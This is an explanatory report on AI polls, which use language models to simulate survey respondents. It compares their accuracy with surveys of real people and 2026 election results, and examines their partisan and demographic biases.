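# AI polls as a substitute for public opinion: whether their errors can be predicted, and the risks for policy

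## What is an AI poll, and how does it differ from a survey?

An AI poll uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to estimate public opinion without interviewing people. The pollster describes a person or group to the model, adds a survey question, and treats the output as a guide to how real people would answer. The practice is also called silicon sampling or synthetic sampling. The results look like those of any other poll, with a percentage for each answer and a breakdown by party, age or race.

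### How a survey estimates opinion

In a survey, a pollster questions a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand people and uses their answers to estimate what a whole population thinks. In June, Siena Research Institute (2026), a polling center in New York State, asked 1,120 of the state's registered voters whether things were on the right track. The overall result, which pollsters call the topline, was 44% for "right track", 41% for "wrong direction" and 15% with no opinion. Results differed widely between subgroups, with 60% of Democrats choosing "right track" compared with 28% of Republicans.

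The inference depends on how those people got into the sample. Pew Research Center, an American research organization, draws home addresses at random from a national list and invites people by mail, so nobody can sign themselves up. Opt-in surveys take volunteers and tend to cost less. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of survey methods, writes in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* that the two can give similar results on questions such as presidential approval, but that opt-in polls have been wrong about young adults and rare behaviors.

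Even a perfectly random sample misses the truth by a little, because who gets picked is a matter of chance. This is called sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,120 people and an even split, that comes to 2.9 percentage points. Siena Research Institute reported 3.6; weighting, explained below, widens the margin. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many people. Pew Research Center, in *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), reported a margin of 1.8 points for a survey of 3,488 people. Another of its surveys that summer had 9,750 people and still had a margin of 1.4. Margins are larger for subgroups. A subgroup of a hundred people has a margin of almost ten points, and Fox News (2026) doesn't publish results for any smaller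 than that.

Samples also over-represent some groups, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, and that 70% of graduates and 50% of everyone else back a proposal. The raw result is 62%. Counting each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half brings it to 58%, which reflects the population's real make-up. Post-stratification gets the same result by estimating opinion separately within each group, multiplying each estimate by the group's share of the population, and adding up the products. Where a group has too few respondents for a reliable estimate, many pollsters use multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), a statistical model that estimates opinion in small groups partly from similar groups' answers.

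Weighting can't correct for a trait the pollster can't see. If the graduates who hang up on pollsters think differently from the graduates who talk to them, the weighted figure will be biased, and a sample ten times as large will be biased by about as much. Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in the comparison, points to 81 probability-based samples that all overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Chance alone would have produced errors in both directions. A high response rate doesn't guarantee an unbiased sample either. The 2020 American National Election Study had a response rate of 36.7%, and research that Verasight cites still found Trump supporters less likely to take part.

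The average squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias plus its sampling variance, and only the variance shrinks as the sample grows. Because simulated respondents cost almost nothing, anyone running an AI poll can add thousands more until the variance is close to zero, but this does not reduce the bias.

### Why pollsters look for alternatives

Fewer people now answer polls. Pew got responses from 36% of the people it phoned in 1997, but only 6% by 2018. In *Using AI for Political Polling*, Schneier, Berger and colleagues (2024) name this decline as one of the two main reasons polling fails, the other being that people don't always tell pollsters what they think. Pew now relies on a standing panel, and 92% of the panelists it sampled in August 2026 responded, but the rate falls to 3% when Pew counts everyone who declined the original invitation or later dropped out. A low response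 rate makes each completed interview more expensive and leaves more room for bias, though it doesn't prove that a result is biased.

The Verasight report *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) puts the price of 15,000 interviews on the firm's own panel at around $65,000 to $70,000, or roughly $4.50 each. The total is a lot for a town council, though a national campaign could manage it.

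### How people make an AI poll

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the term silicon sampling in the journal *Political Analysis*. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, first-person backstories that matched the make-up of a real population, and had it answer as each of those people. The same year, in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer seven policy questions as members of 80 demographic groups, with each question asked 100 times per group. The 56,000 answers cost about $18. The researchers compared these answers with the Cooperative Election Study, an online survey of some 60,000 Americans, and found a good match along ideological lines (correlations typically above 85%) but a much poorer one by age, race and gender. The model, whose training data ended in September 2021, also wrongly predicted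 that liberals would oppose American involvement in Ukraine and conservatives would support it.

For example, one of those seven questions is whether authorities should get time to check the juvenile and mental health records of any gun buyer under 21. The possible answers are support, scored 1, and oppose, scored 2.

The most common approach is the single-individual query, in which the model answers as one member of a group. The description of that person is called the persona, and the simulated person is called a synthetic respondent. Sanders and colleagues asked for a letter to the editor from a young, liberal, non-white man, preceded by a number summing up the writer's position. The model returned a 1, followed by a paragraph calling the checks common sense. In a later paper, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier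 (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, asked for a score and one sentence of justification instead of a letter. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the view of someone picked at random from a group such as conservative white women, and repeated each request twenty times to estimate how opinion was split within the group. If 14 of the 20 answers were "support", the estimate for that group would be 70%. The method relies on the randomness in how a model picks its words, but there is often so little that the model gives the same answer all twenty times.

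Gong and colleagues compare this with a direct-distribution query, which asks the model once for the percentage of the same group that would choose each answer to the same question. For the gun question, it would return two numbers that add up to 100, say 78 and 22. This task is closer to a political analyst guessing how a poll will turn out than to a respondent answering it. In this study, the guesses were generally closer to the human answers than the role-play was. They also took fewer queries. Covering 84 questions and 20 groups took 33,600 single-individual queries, while the direct approach needs 1,680, one for each pairing of question and group. (The team ran it four times to try different wordings.) But the direct approach provides no synthetic respondent whom a campaign could ask a follow-up question, or show an advertisement and ask again.

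A researcher can get the same kind of distribution more quickly, without having the model write an answer. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The researcher can pose the gun question, stop where the answer belongs, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2". If they are 0.70 and 0.20, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, rescaling gives 78% support and 22% opposition. This takes one query, provided that the company behind the model lets users see the probabilities. The percentages describe the model's next word and may not reflect how people divide on the question. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which the resulting distributions were too uniform in some cases and too spread out in others.

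Some researchers fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on a chosen set of examples, in this case past surveys. Each example pairs a group and a question with the share of real respondents in that group who gave each answer, and the training moves the model's output toward those shares. A model fine-tuned this way would answer the gun question based on how people had answered earlier questions. Morris and colleagues argue that for questions about new events, the examples would have to come from new surveys, so the pollster would still have to pay for the interviews the model was supposed to replace.

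A digital twin, as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses the term, is a base model combined with rich data about one real person. The persona becomes a long record of what that person has told researchers before, and the model answers the gun question as him or her. Because the person exists, researchers can check the model's answers against the person's own. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models each respondent's answers to one part of a 2024 Taiwanese election survey and had them predict the same respondent's answers to other questions. They consider this a stricter test than comparing percentages, because a model can match a group's totals while getting individual members' answers wrong.

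The industry uses the term more loosely. Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest commercial-style system they could. They took the demographics of real, anonymous Americans from census data and used statistical models to fill in party, ideology and past vote. One persona is a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina, with a high school diploma or less and a household income under $25,000. He is a very liberal independent who did not vote in 2024 and gets his news from network or local television. The researchers gave the model each persona as the record of a background interview, followed by 16 survey questions, and it returned a probability for every possible answer. The instructions also specified that "don't know" should come up 2 to 5% of the time on presidential approval and 18 to 35% on obscure policy, so the prompt partly determined how uncertain the public would appear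 in the results.

Most AI polls must then combine their group results into a topline. A direct-distribution query can ask about the whole country at once, but many makers work group by group. Sanders and colleagues collected a hundred answers from every group regardless of its size, so their raw total did not represent any actual population. Post-stratification corrects this by weighting each group's simulated answers by its share of the population, just as a survey weights human answers. But it requires the size of each group, and the census does not record party or ideology. Those shares have to come from surveys of people, so even a poll with no human respondents usually depends on data from some.

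### Replacing respondents or supplementing them

How much this matters depends on what the simulated answers are used for. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, starts with a modest use, which is running synthetic respondents through a draft questionnaire to find confusing wording or broken branching before any human sees it. This produces no estimate of opinion. Filling in missing answers, or estimating the opinions of groups the survey barely reached, is more consequential. It resembles MRP, but MRP's assumptions are explicit and anyone can inspect them, while a prompted model may extrapolate in ways that nobody can trace.

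The task force is most worried about vendors who sell results with no human respondents. It objects even to the phrase "synthetic samples", arguing that the method is not a sampling design. The standard framework for survey quality, total survey error, traces mistakes to steps such as reaching people and getting them to answer, so most of it doesn't apply to a poll without respondents.

Gong and colleagues also expect AI to be most valuable as a supplement. They suggest using the model where it is likely to be accurate and interviewing people where it isn't. Schneier, Berger and colleagues go further. They expect that AI will eventually fill out the survey and humans will fill the gaps, the reverse of what happens today. They think anyone uneasy about that should be about as uneasy about current polling. However, a pollster can see which groups in a survey have too few respondents. An AI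 poll produces answers for every group, so someone has to know by other means where the model is wrong.

### Measuring opinion or forecasting a result

One defense of even full replacement is that polls are already a kind of forecast. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting, distinguishes measurements from forecasts. A measurement has to refer to something that exists and has a quantity, while a forecast concerns a number that doesn't exist yet. The count of ballots for a candidate is, or will be, a hard fact, but the percentage of likely voters who would choose that candidate today is much less real. Forecasters can predict the ballot count without speaking to any voters, and many experts think presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency largely predict the result. A language model is another tool for making that prediction, and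 Recht considers such models excellent at prediction.

Recht also criticizes ordinary pollsters, who adjust their samples with predictive models of their own. Those models might predict the election result without the interviews, but that prediction would still not be a measurement. Recht also argues that no one has satisfactorily explained what it means to measure public opinion. When Pew found that simulated and human answers differed, Recht asked which set was right. Morris and colleagues call AI polls predictions, not measurements, and classify MRP the same way.

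So the line between an AI poll and a survey is blurry, but a survey still contains new observations, however heavily the pollster adjusts them. The people who answered the Ukraine question in 2022 had lived through the invasion, while GPT-3.5's training data ended before it. Election forecasts can also be checked against the vote. An AI poll on checks for young gun buyers predicts only what a survey would have found, so if the AI poll replaces the survey, there is no result to check it against.

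## How close do AI polls come to surveys of real people?

Researchers usually test an AI poll by asking a sample of people the same questions and comparing the percentages. When the poll asks how people will vote, they can also compare it with the election result. Published errors range from less than one percentage point to more than thirty, depending mostly on the question.

### The 2026 Senate elections

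The most recent test is Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which Morris, Leff and Enns published on November 18, 2026. They simulated voters in 14 competitive races. For each state, they drew 1,000 personas from a table that splits the population into 21 million combinations of characteristics, adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day and later compared both the forecasts and averages of ordinary polls from the day of the freeze with preliminary returns.

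They scored both on the two-party margin, the gap between the Democrat and the Republican when only their votes are counted. A race that ends 52 to 48 has a margin of 4 points, so a 50–50 forecast misses the margin by 4 points but each candidate's share by only 2. To combine the 14 races, the researchers squared the miss in each race, averaged the squares and took the square root. This measure, the root-mean-square error, gives large misses more weight.

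| | AI poll | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls of real people did better on all three measures, but only modestly. They called one more winner out of 14, which could easily be luck, and random guessing would get about seven right on average. Most of the difference in error comes from the AI poll's larger partisan bias. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, and removing the bias leaves a typical error of about 6.0 points for the AI poll and 5.1 for the real polls. So GPT-6-sol was nearly as good as the real polls at estimating how the states differed from one another, but worse at estimating how Democratic the year would be overall. Some of its accuracy on the differences between states may have come from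 the 2024 results built into the personas.

Election results also depend on who turns out. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, explains that surveys capture candidate preferences fairly accurately, but people are bad at predicting whether they will vote, especially in midterms. The figures 8.3 and 6.4 therefore reflect errors about turnout as well as opinion. Comparing them is still useful because the polls faced the same problem.

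Because Verasight sells surveys of real people, it would be useful for other teams to repeat the test, though anyone can check a forecast against the vote. The researchers also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before its publication, which will allow a similar test on questions other than the Senate vote.

### Forecasts and backtests

Most earlier tests were backtests, in which researchers apply a method to something that has already happened. Argyle and colleagues, who introduced silicon sampling, had a language model predict the votes of thousands of people in the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020. The predictions matched 90% of the votes those people reported. But the news articles and encyclopedias used to train a model may have included who won and how different groups voted. Verasight points out that a backtest can't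 separate the effect of this training data from skill at predicting people. GPT-6-sol's training data could not have included the 2026 Senate results, because they did not exist yet.

Backtests can also mislead when the model has no memory of the event, because a researcher who knows the right answer can keep adjusting the instructions until the model produces it. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) tried four combinations of model and instructions on three questions, and a different combination was most accurate on each. The most accurate combination for voting intention for Congress was the least accurate for approval of President Trump. Someone who tuned an AI poll to match the last election could therefore make it less accurate on other subjects without noticing.

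StatSocial sells digital twins based on individuals' observed behavior. In its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* (2026), the company advertises results within 0.7 points of the 2024 popular vote for both candidates. Because the benchmark was published after the vote was known, this is much weaker evidence than an equally close forecast made in October 2024 would be. The company's other comparisons, across 28 topic categories, also use named public sources, including Pew and Gallup, whose findings could have been in a model's training data.

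Even a sound validation may become outdated, because an AI polling product may change slightly after it is tested. According to Verasight, Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

In *Polling Without People*, a second team (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2026 midterms during the campaign. They gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, current news. The personas then went through steps meant to imitate how people answer survey questions about turnout and candidates. The researchers used multilevel regression with post-stratification to turn one week of answers into national and district estimates for the House of Representatives.

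The result was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The added detail had moved the estimate toward the Democrats, which was the right direction judging by the polls, but much too far. Jonaitis and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't settle how accurate the method is, since the polling average could be off. If House polls leaned as far toward Republicans as the Senate polls did, the true lead would be about 12.5 points and the simulation would have missed by about 6.

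Verasight's personas were too Republican compared with the vote, while those of Jonaitis and colleagues were more Democratic than the polls. The two teams simulated different contests with different methods, so no single cause of these opposite errors stands out. Still, a client who bought either AI poll that fall would have had little reason to suspect which way it leaned.

### Comparisons with surveys

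Election results can be used to check only a small share of poll questions, so AI polls on everything else have to be compared with surveys of real people. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026) tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls, and examined "timely and topical" questions separately. They found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups.

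One problem is that the simulated public sometimes gave an answer almost unanimously, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study. If 65% of people support a policy and an AI poll puts the figure at 97%, the poll identifies the majority correctly but misses almost all of the opposition. Pew isn't a neutral party either, since it runs surveys too and holds that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. Unlike Verasight, though, it is a nonprofit.

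In June 2026, Morris and colleagues published question-by-question results from a test of their commercial-style system. GPT-5.4 answered 16 questions for 1,000 personas, and the researchers compared its answers with about 15,000 interviews from Verasight's panel. For each question they calculated the mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated and human percentages across the possible answers. For example, if 40% of people approve of the president, 55% disapprove and 5% don't know, and the AI poll gives 43%, 53% and 4%, the gaps are 3, 2 and 1 points, so the mean absolute error is 2 points.

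Across the 16 questions, the mean absolute error averaged 6.6 points, with a median of 5.7. But a mean absolute error of 10 points is a bigger mistake on a question with five possible answers than on one with three, because there are more gaps to add up. Half the sum of the gaps is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two results to match, which is 3% in the example above. The last column of the table gives this share for some of the questions.

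| Question | Possible answers | Mean absolute error | Share who would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 points | 10% |
| Iran operation a good use of taxes | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Approval of new tariffs | 5 | 5.3 points | 13% |
| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 points | 16% |
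| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| How much people had heard about the Venezuela strike | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

A real poll would not have matched the benchmark exactly either. To estimate how much it would differ, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 random interviews from their data and measured how much the results varied. The AI poll's error was close to this sampling noise on Trump's approval and the vote for Congress. On most other questions, the error was well above the noise, and simulating more people did not help.

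The comparison may slightly overstate the AI poll's accuracy, because the researchers used the same panel to estimate the personas' politics and to weight the results. If the panel is unrepresentative in some way, the AI poll will tend to share the flaw, and the AI poll and the panel will agree more closely with each other than either does with the public.

Only part of the error came from the language model. The statistical estimates of the personas' party, past vote and other traits differed from the real distributions by 3.6 points on average, and the researchers attributed the remaining 3.0 points to the model. That subtraction assumes the two errors add up, but they may partly cancel or compound.

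Having the model reason step by step about each persona cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude made almost no difference, which suggests that the two have similar biases. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the model treated the news summary as a guide to what every persona should think.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

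Verasight's earlier reports show the same contrast between questions about Trump or voting and questions about policy. In its first study, in 2025, Verasight simulated 1,500 of its own respondents and asked about Trump's approval, the vote for Congress and whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes. The AI poll was about four points off on Trump's approval. On zoning, it put the wrong side in the lead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. In September 2025, an AI poll by Morris and colleagues came within one point on the vote for Congress but missed by 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status.

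The broadest of these tests had the worst results. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) invited other researchers to submit questions. They asked 2,000 American adults these questions and had GPT-5.2 answer them in the role of each adult. Over 52 questions, the mean absolute error was 14.5 points. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1, and highest for health care, at 23.4. On whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, the AI poll was off by 33 points.

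These figures exclude questions that allowed several answers, which the researchers dropped from the main analysis because the model did so badly on them. The model never chose 24 of the 77 options on those questions, including one that 40% of the human respondents picked.

One likely cause of the pattern is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test's answers, such as published poll results. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval rating. A model trained on them can come close by repeating them, even if it can't predict how a given person would respond to something new.

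Contamination makes the method look better than it is. An approval rating reproduced from polls in the training data may still be quite accurate, at least until opinion shifts. But a town council that sees an error of two points on presidential approval may expect a similar error on local zoning, where the training data contain far fewer polls. Where there are plenty of polls, the council could just read them. Morris and colleagues make the same point about their own best results.

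Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the most accurate results in Morris and Leff's January study was on whether people would want to visit a hypothetical theme park called "Trump Land". The error was only 3.8 points, and the model's training data is unlikely to have included many polls on that question. As with presidential approval, party largely determines the answer. The personas included party and 2024 vote, so the model only had to predict how Republicans and Democrats would feel about a park named after Trump.

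This also helps explain two foreign policy results in the June test. The error was 4.6 points on whether the military operation in Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money, but 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the strike in Venezuela. Opinion on a president's military action tends to follow party, while how much someone has heard about it depends more on how closely they follow the news. The Venezuela strike also took place after GPT-5.4's training had ended, according to Morris and colleagues.

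How familiar a question is to the model can also depend on its wording. Pollsters often ask whether the country is on the right track, yet the June test was off by 7.8 points on its question about the country's direction. That question offered unusual answers, including one that said things were going poorly and "major, disruptive changes are needed". Published right-track results would not have shown how many people would choose that answer.

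The subject of a question doesn't reliably predict how accurate an AI poll will be. Even on immigration, one of the most heavily polled subjects in American politics, Verasight's errors ranged from 4.1 points for skilled workers to more than 11 for undocumented immigrants.

### The favorable evidence

Some studies report much better results. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, used a 2024 Chilean survey with 1,482 face-to-face interviews and a response rate of 61.3%, far higher than in most American polls. They turned each respondent into a persona based on traits such as age, region, education and occupation. A second version added political interest and ideology. After trying 13 models on one question, they tested four on 16 questions, which produced 189,696 synthetic answers.

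On some questions about trust in institutions, more than nine in ten synthetic answers were correct (an accuracy above 0.90). The F1-score was also above 0.90. This score combines precision (how often the model was right when it gave a particular answer) with recall (the share of people giving that answer whom the model identified). Results were much worse on other questions. GPT-4o-mini's F1-score was 40 percentage points lower for a question about the state of the economy than for trust in political parties, and 18 points lower for whether democracy is always preferable.

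High scores like these can be misleading when most people agree. If 90% of people distrust political parties, a model that answers "distrust" every time will have an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1-score of 0.95 for that answer, even though it fails to identify any of the other 10%. González-Bustamante and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can mislead like this. They conclude that synthetic respondents can reproduce broad patterns but have limited realism, and recommend using them mainly for pilot work and to complement surveys.

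The trust results are useful to someone who only wants the overall result, since it may be enough to know that nearly everyone distrusts the parties. They are less impressive because the models did not do well on questions where Chileans were closely divided.

The most substantial test of a commercial product comes from Britain. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University compared the synthetic audience of the company Electric Twin with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick favorable results afterward. The questions covered personal finances, grocery shopping, social media and British military intervention in Ukraine. On most of them, Electric Twin's results fell within the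 range of the human samples.

Falling within the range of human survey results means less when that range is wide. Voting intention differed by as much as 20 points from one service's human sample to another's, so an AI poll could fall within that range and still be far from the true figure. Weighting reduced the differences between services by more than 80%, so matching the weighted results would be a considerably harder test. The human samples were also not random. They came from online services of the kind that, as Dimock notes, fake respondents and AI bots increasingly get into, though the researchers screened out the bots and duplicate accounts they found.

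Electric Twin paid for the study, and both authors own shares in the company, which gives them at least as strong an interest as Verasight's, in the opposite direction. Even so, the study makes a fair point that many businesses would otherwise buy one cheap online sample and trust it. It found that the choice of supplier alone could change the answer substantially. An AI poll might be no worse than some of those samples, but it would have to be better than them to replace a carefully drawn survey.

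### Right totals from wrong individuals

Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in the topline. In Verasight's first study, the model recorded about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him. If 60% of the public disapproved, that alone would move 12 points from disapproval to approval. The topline was only about four points off, so other mistakes must have offset much of this shift, which may not happen on other questions.

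Ku and colleagues used Taiwanese respondents' answers to one part of an election survey to predict their answers to another part, and report that the models predicted 52% of individual answers correctly. How good that is depends on the questions, since random guessing would get half of them right if each had two possible answers but only a fifth if each had five. The models still got nearly half of the answers wrong, despite having a good deal of information about each person.

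AI polls can be more accurate when the model has richer information about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier study that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin that gets 68% right scores 85%.

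This adjustment is reasonable, since we can't expect a model to predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do. But each interview took two hours, and Morris and colleagues point out that the resulting twins did not significantly outperform simpler personas on personality questions or economic games. To reach this level of accuracy, a pollster would first have to recruit and interview a thousand people at length, which is more work than an ordinary survey.

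## Which way do the errors run, and whose views are misstated?

An AI poll with an average error of six points might favor one party, make the public look more united than it is, or badly misjudge one group while getting everyone else about right. Each of these faults can occur without the others, and all of them can be present even when the poll's overall result is nearly right.

### Averages, spread and group differences

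Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 1 to 5, and two AI polls estimate their answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Real people | AI poll A | AI poll B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly oppose | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, oppose | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3, neutral | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4, support | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5, strongly support | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Average sentiment (mean) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
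| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Poll A gets average sentiment exactly right, but it shows no supporters and no strong opponents. A politician who relied on it would be surprised by both groups. Poll B gets the amount of disagreement right but moves every answer one step toward support, so a proposal that people oppose by two to one appears to have two-to-one support. A poll can also make the spread too wide, showing strong feelings on both sides of an issue that most people are lukewarm about.

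On a question with only two answers, a poll that gets the mean right also gets the spread right, because the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where the mean, p, is the share of people who say yes. The poll can still be wrong about groups. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a law, and the parties are equally large, overall support is 50%. An AI poll would also arrive at 50% if it put the parties at 95% and 5%, or at 55% and 45%.

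The total variance of the answers is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. In the real public of this example, that is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. In the 95-to-5 poll, it is about 0.05 + 0.20, which also comes to 0.25. The poll's members of each party are too similar and its parties are too different, and these two errors cancel exactly in the total variance.

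### Partisan bias

So far, the partisan lean of AI polls has changed from test to test, so pollsters cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris 2025), Verasight's first report on the method, found that the AI answers leaned against Trump. In the survey, 42% of people approved of Trump and 55% disapproved. When GPT-4o-mini answered as the same people, 39% approved and 60% disapproved, which widened the gap from 13 points to 21. The model overstated mild disapproval by 8 points and understated strong disapproval by 4, so it also made the public's disapproval look less intense than it was.

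A simpler method, which asks models to predict overall results instead of playing individual voters, leaned much further toward the Democrats during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) studied predictions collected almost daily from nine versions of models such as GPT-4o and Claude. The models predicted what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favorable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the paper compared these predictions with five ordinary polls. All nine overstated Harris's favorability. The median prediction for her was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both predicted more than 80%. Internet access didn't reliably reduce the error.

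The errors for Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll used for comparison. Predictions were typically 5 to 8 points lower than Quinnipiac's and Gallup's figures, but higher than those from the other three polls. Compared with those three, the predictions were too high for both candidates, which a bias toward Democrats can't explain by itself. Parikh and colleagues suggest that uneven training text may be part of the reason, because the models were trained on a decade of coverage of Trump, whereas Harris had entered the race only months earlier. They also caution that a model's predictions about voters aren't evidence of its own political preferences. The comparison is also imperfect because exit polls cover people who voted, while some of the five polls covered all adults.

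By contrast, Verasight's 2026 Senate forecasts were too Republican. A client who had learned from the firm's 2025 test to shift AI polls toward Republicans would have made those forecasts worse.

Part of the Senate error may have had little to do with AI. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that ordinary polls also generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Verasight had also adjusted its personas to match the 2024 results, when Trump won. The model may then have underestimated how many of his voters had since changed their minds or stayed home, which would have made the forecast too Republican. This explanation is plausible but not established.

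Language models appear to lean left when the pollster does little to steer them. Before releasing a model, companies usually have people rate its answers and then train it to produce more of the answers the raters prefer, a process called preference tuning. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a set of online research notes, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that this tuning made models' opinions less like those of moderate, lower-income internet users and more like those of liberal, educated, high-income and non-religious people, who were common among the raters. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) cites several other studies that found a liberal lean. The Senate forecasts suggest that a pollster's choices about personas and data can outweigh this lean.

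AI polls are more consistent in understating how many people have no opinion. In the 2025 test, 29% of real respondents were unsure whether to limit local zoning rules, but none of the synthetic respondents were. The AI poll put opposition to the limits at 41%, close to the real 43%, but put support at 59% instead of 28%, in effect counting almost all of the undecided as supporters.

### Republicans, Black adults and smaller groups

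Smith and the rest of the Pew team found that their digital twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Morris also found a large error for Black adults. GPT-4o-mini estimated that 85% of them disapproved of Trump, when the real figure was 70%. For young adults, the model estimated 76%, when the real figure was 68%. Both groups lean Democratic, and the model exaggerated the lean. But it underestimated disapproval among people who weren't white, Black or Hispanic, at 40% instead of the actual 60%.

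Shor and colleagues provide the most detailed results by party, in a draft paper based on the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. They had models predict how each of more than 17,000 people had answered 30 policy questions, then added up the predictions. The paper's abstract reports 18 models, but its tables list about 30. Every model in the party comparison had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. The table shows six of these models, with errors in percentage points.

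| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

The two Gemini models have the same median error for the whole public, but the newer one has much larger errors for both parties. Party errors of 20 and 33 points can leave an overall error of about 7 only if they mostly cancel out. Anyone who checked only the overall results would have concluded that the models were equally accurate.

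Companies often promote synthetic respondents as a way to study people whom surveys struggle to reach. Shor and colleagues argue that the method works worst for these people, and give Black Republicans as an example. Their detailed figures, which cover only GPT-3.5 Turbo, support a narrower conclusion. The median error was 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey and 29 points for white Republicans, so the large error for Black Republicans seems to come more from their party than from their rarity. Race made more difference among Democrats. The median error was 9 points for white Democrats and 16 points for Black Democrats, even though the survey included 1,682 Black Democrats.

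On one measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo does look worse for Black Republicans, as it appears to have identified their majority opinion on only half of the questions, compared with 80% for Republicans as a whole. However, a model is more likely to get the majority wrong when a group is closely divided. The survey also included only 121 Black Republicans, so its own percentages for them have a margin of error of about nine points.

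Stereotyping could explain much of this. Shor and colleagues compared how strongly each personal characteristic predicted the models' answers and real people's answers. They found that the models relied heavily on party on every issue, with much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. If a model's answers depend mostly on party, it will produce the same stereotypical views for Black and white Republicans, whether or not real Republicans hold them.

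### Are group differences too large or too small?

Smith reports that Pew found synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Morris and colleagues found the opposite for political parties in their June 2026 test. Their simulated Democrats weren't liberal enough and their simulated Republicans weren't conservative enough, which put both too close to an even split. The mean absolute error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the overall results.

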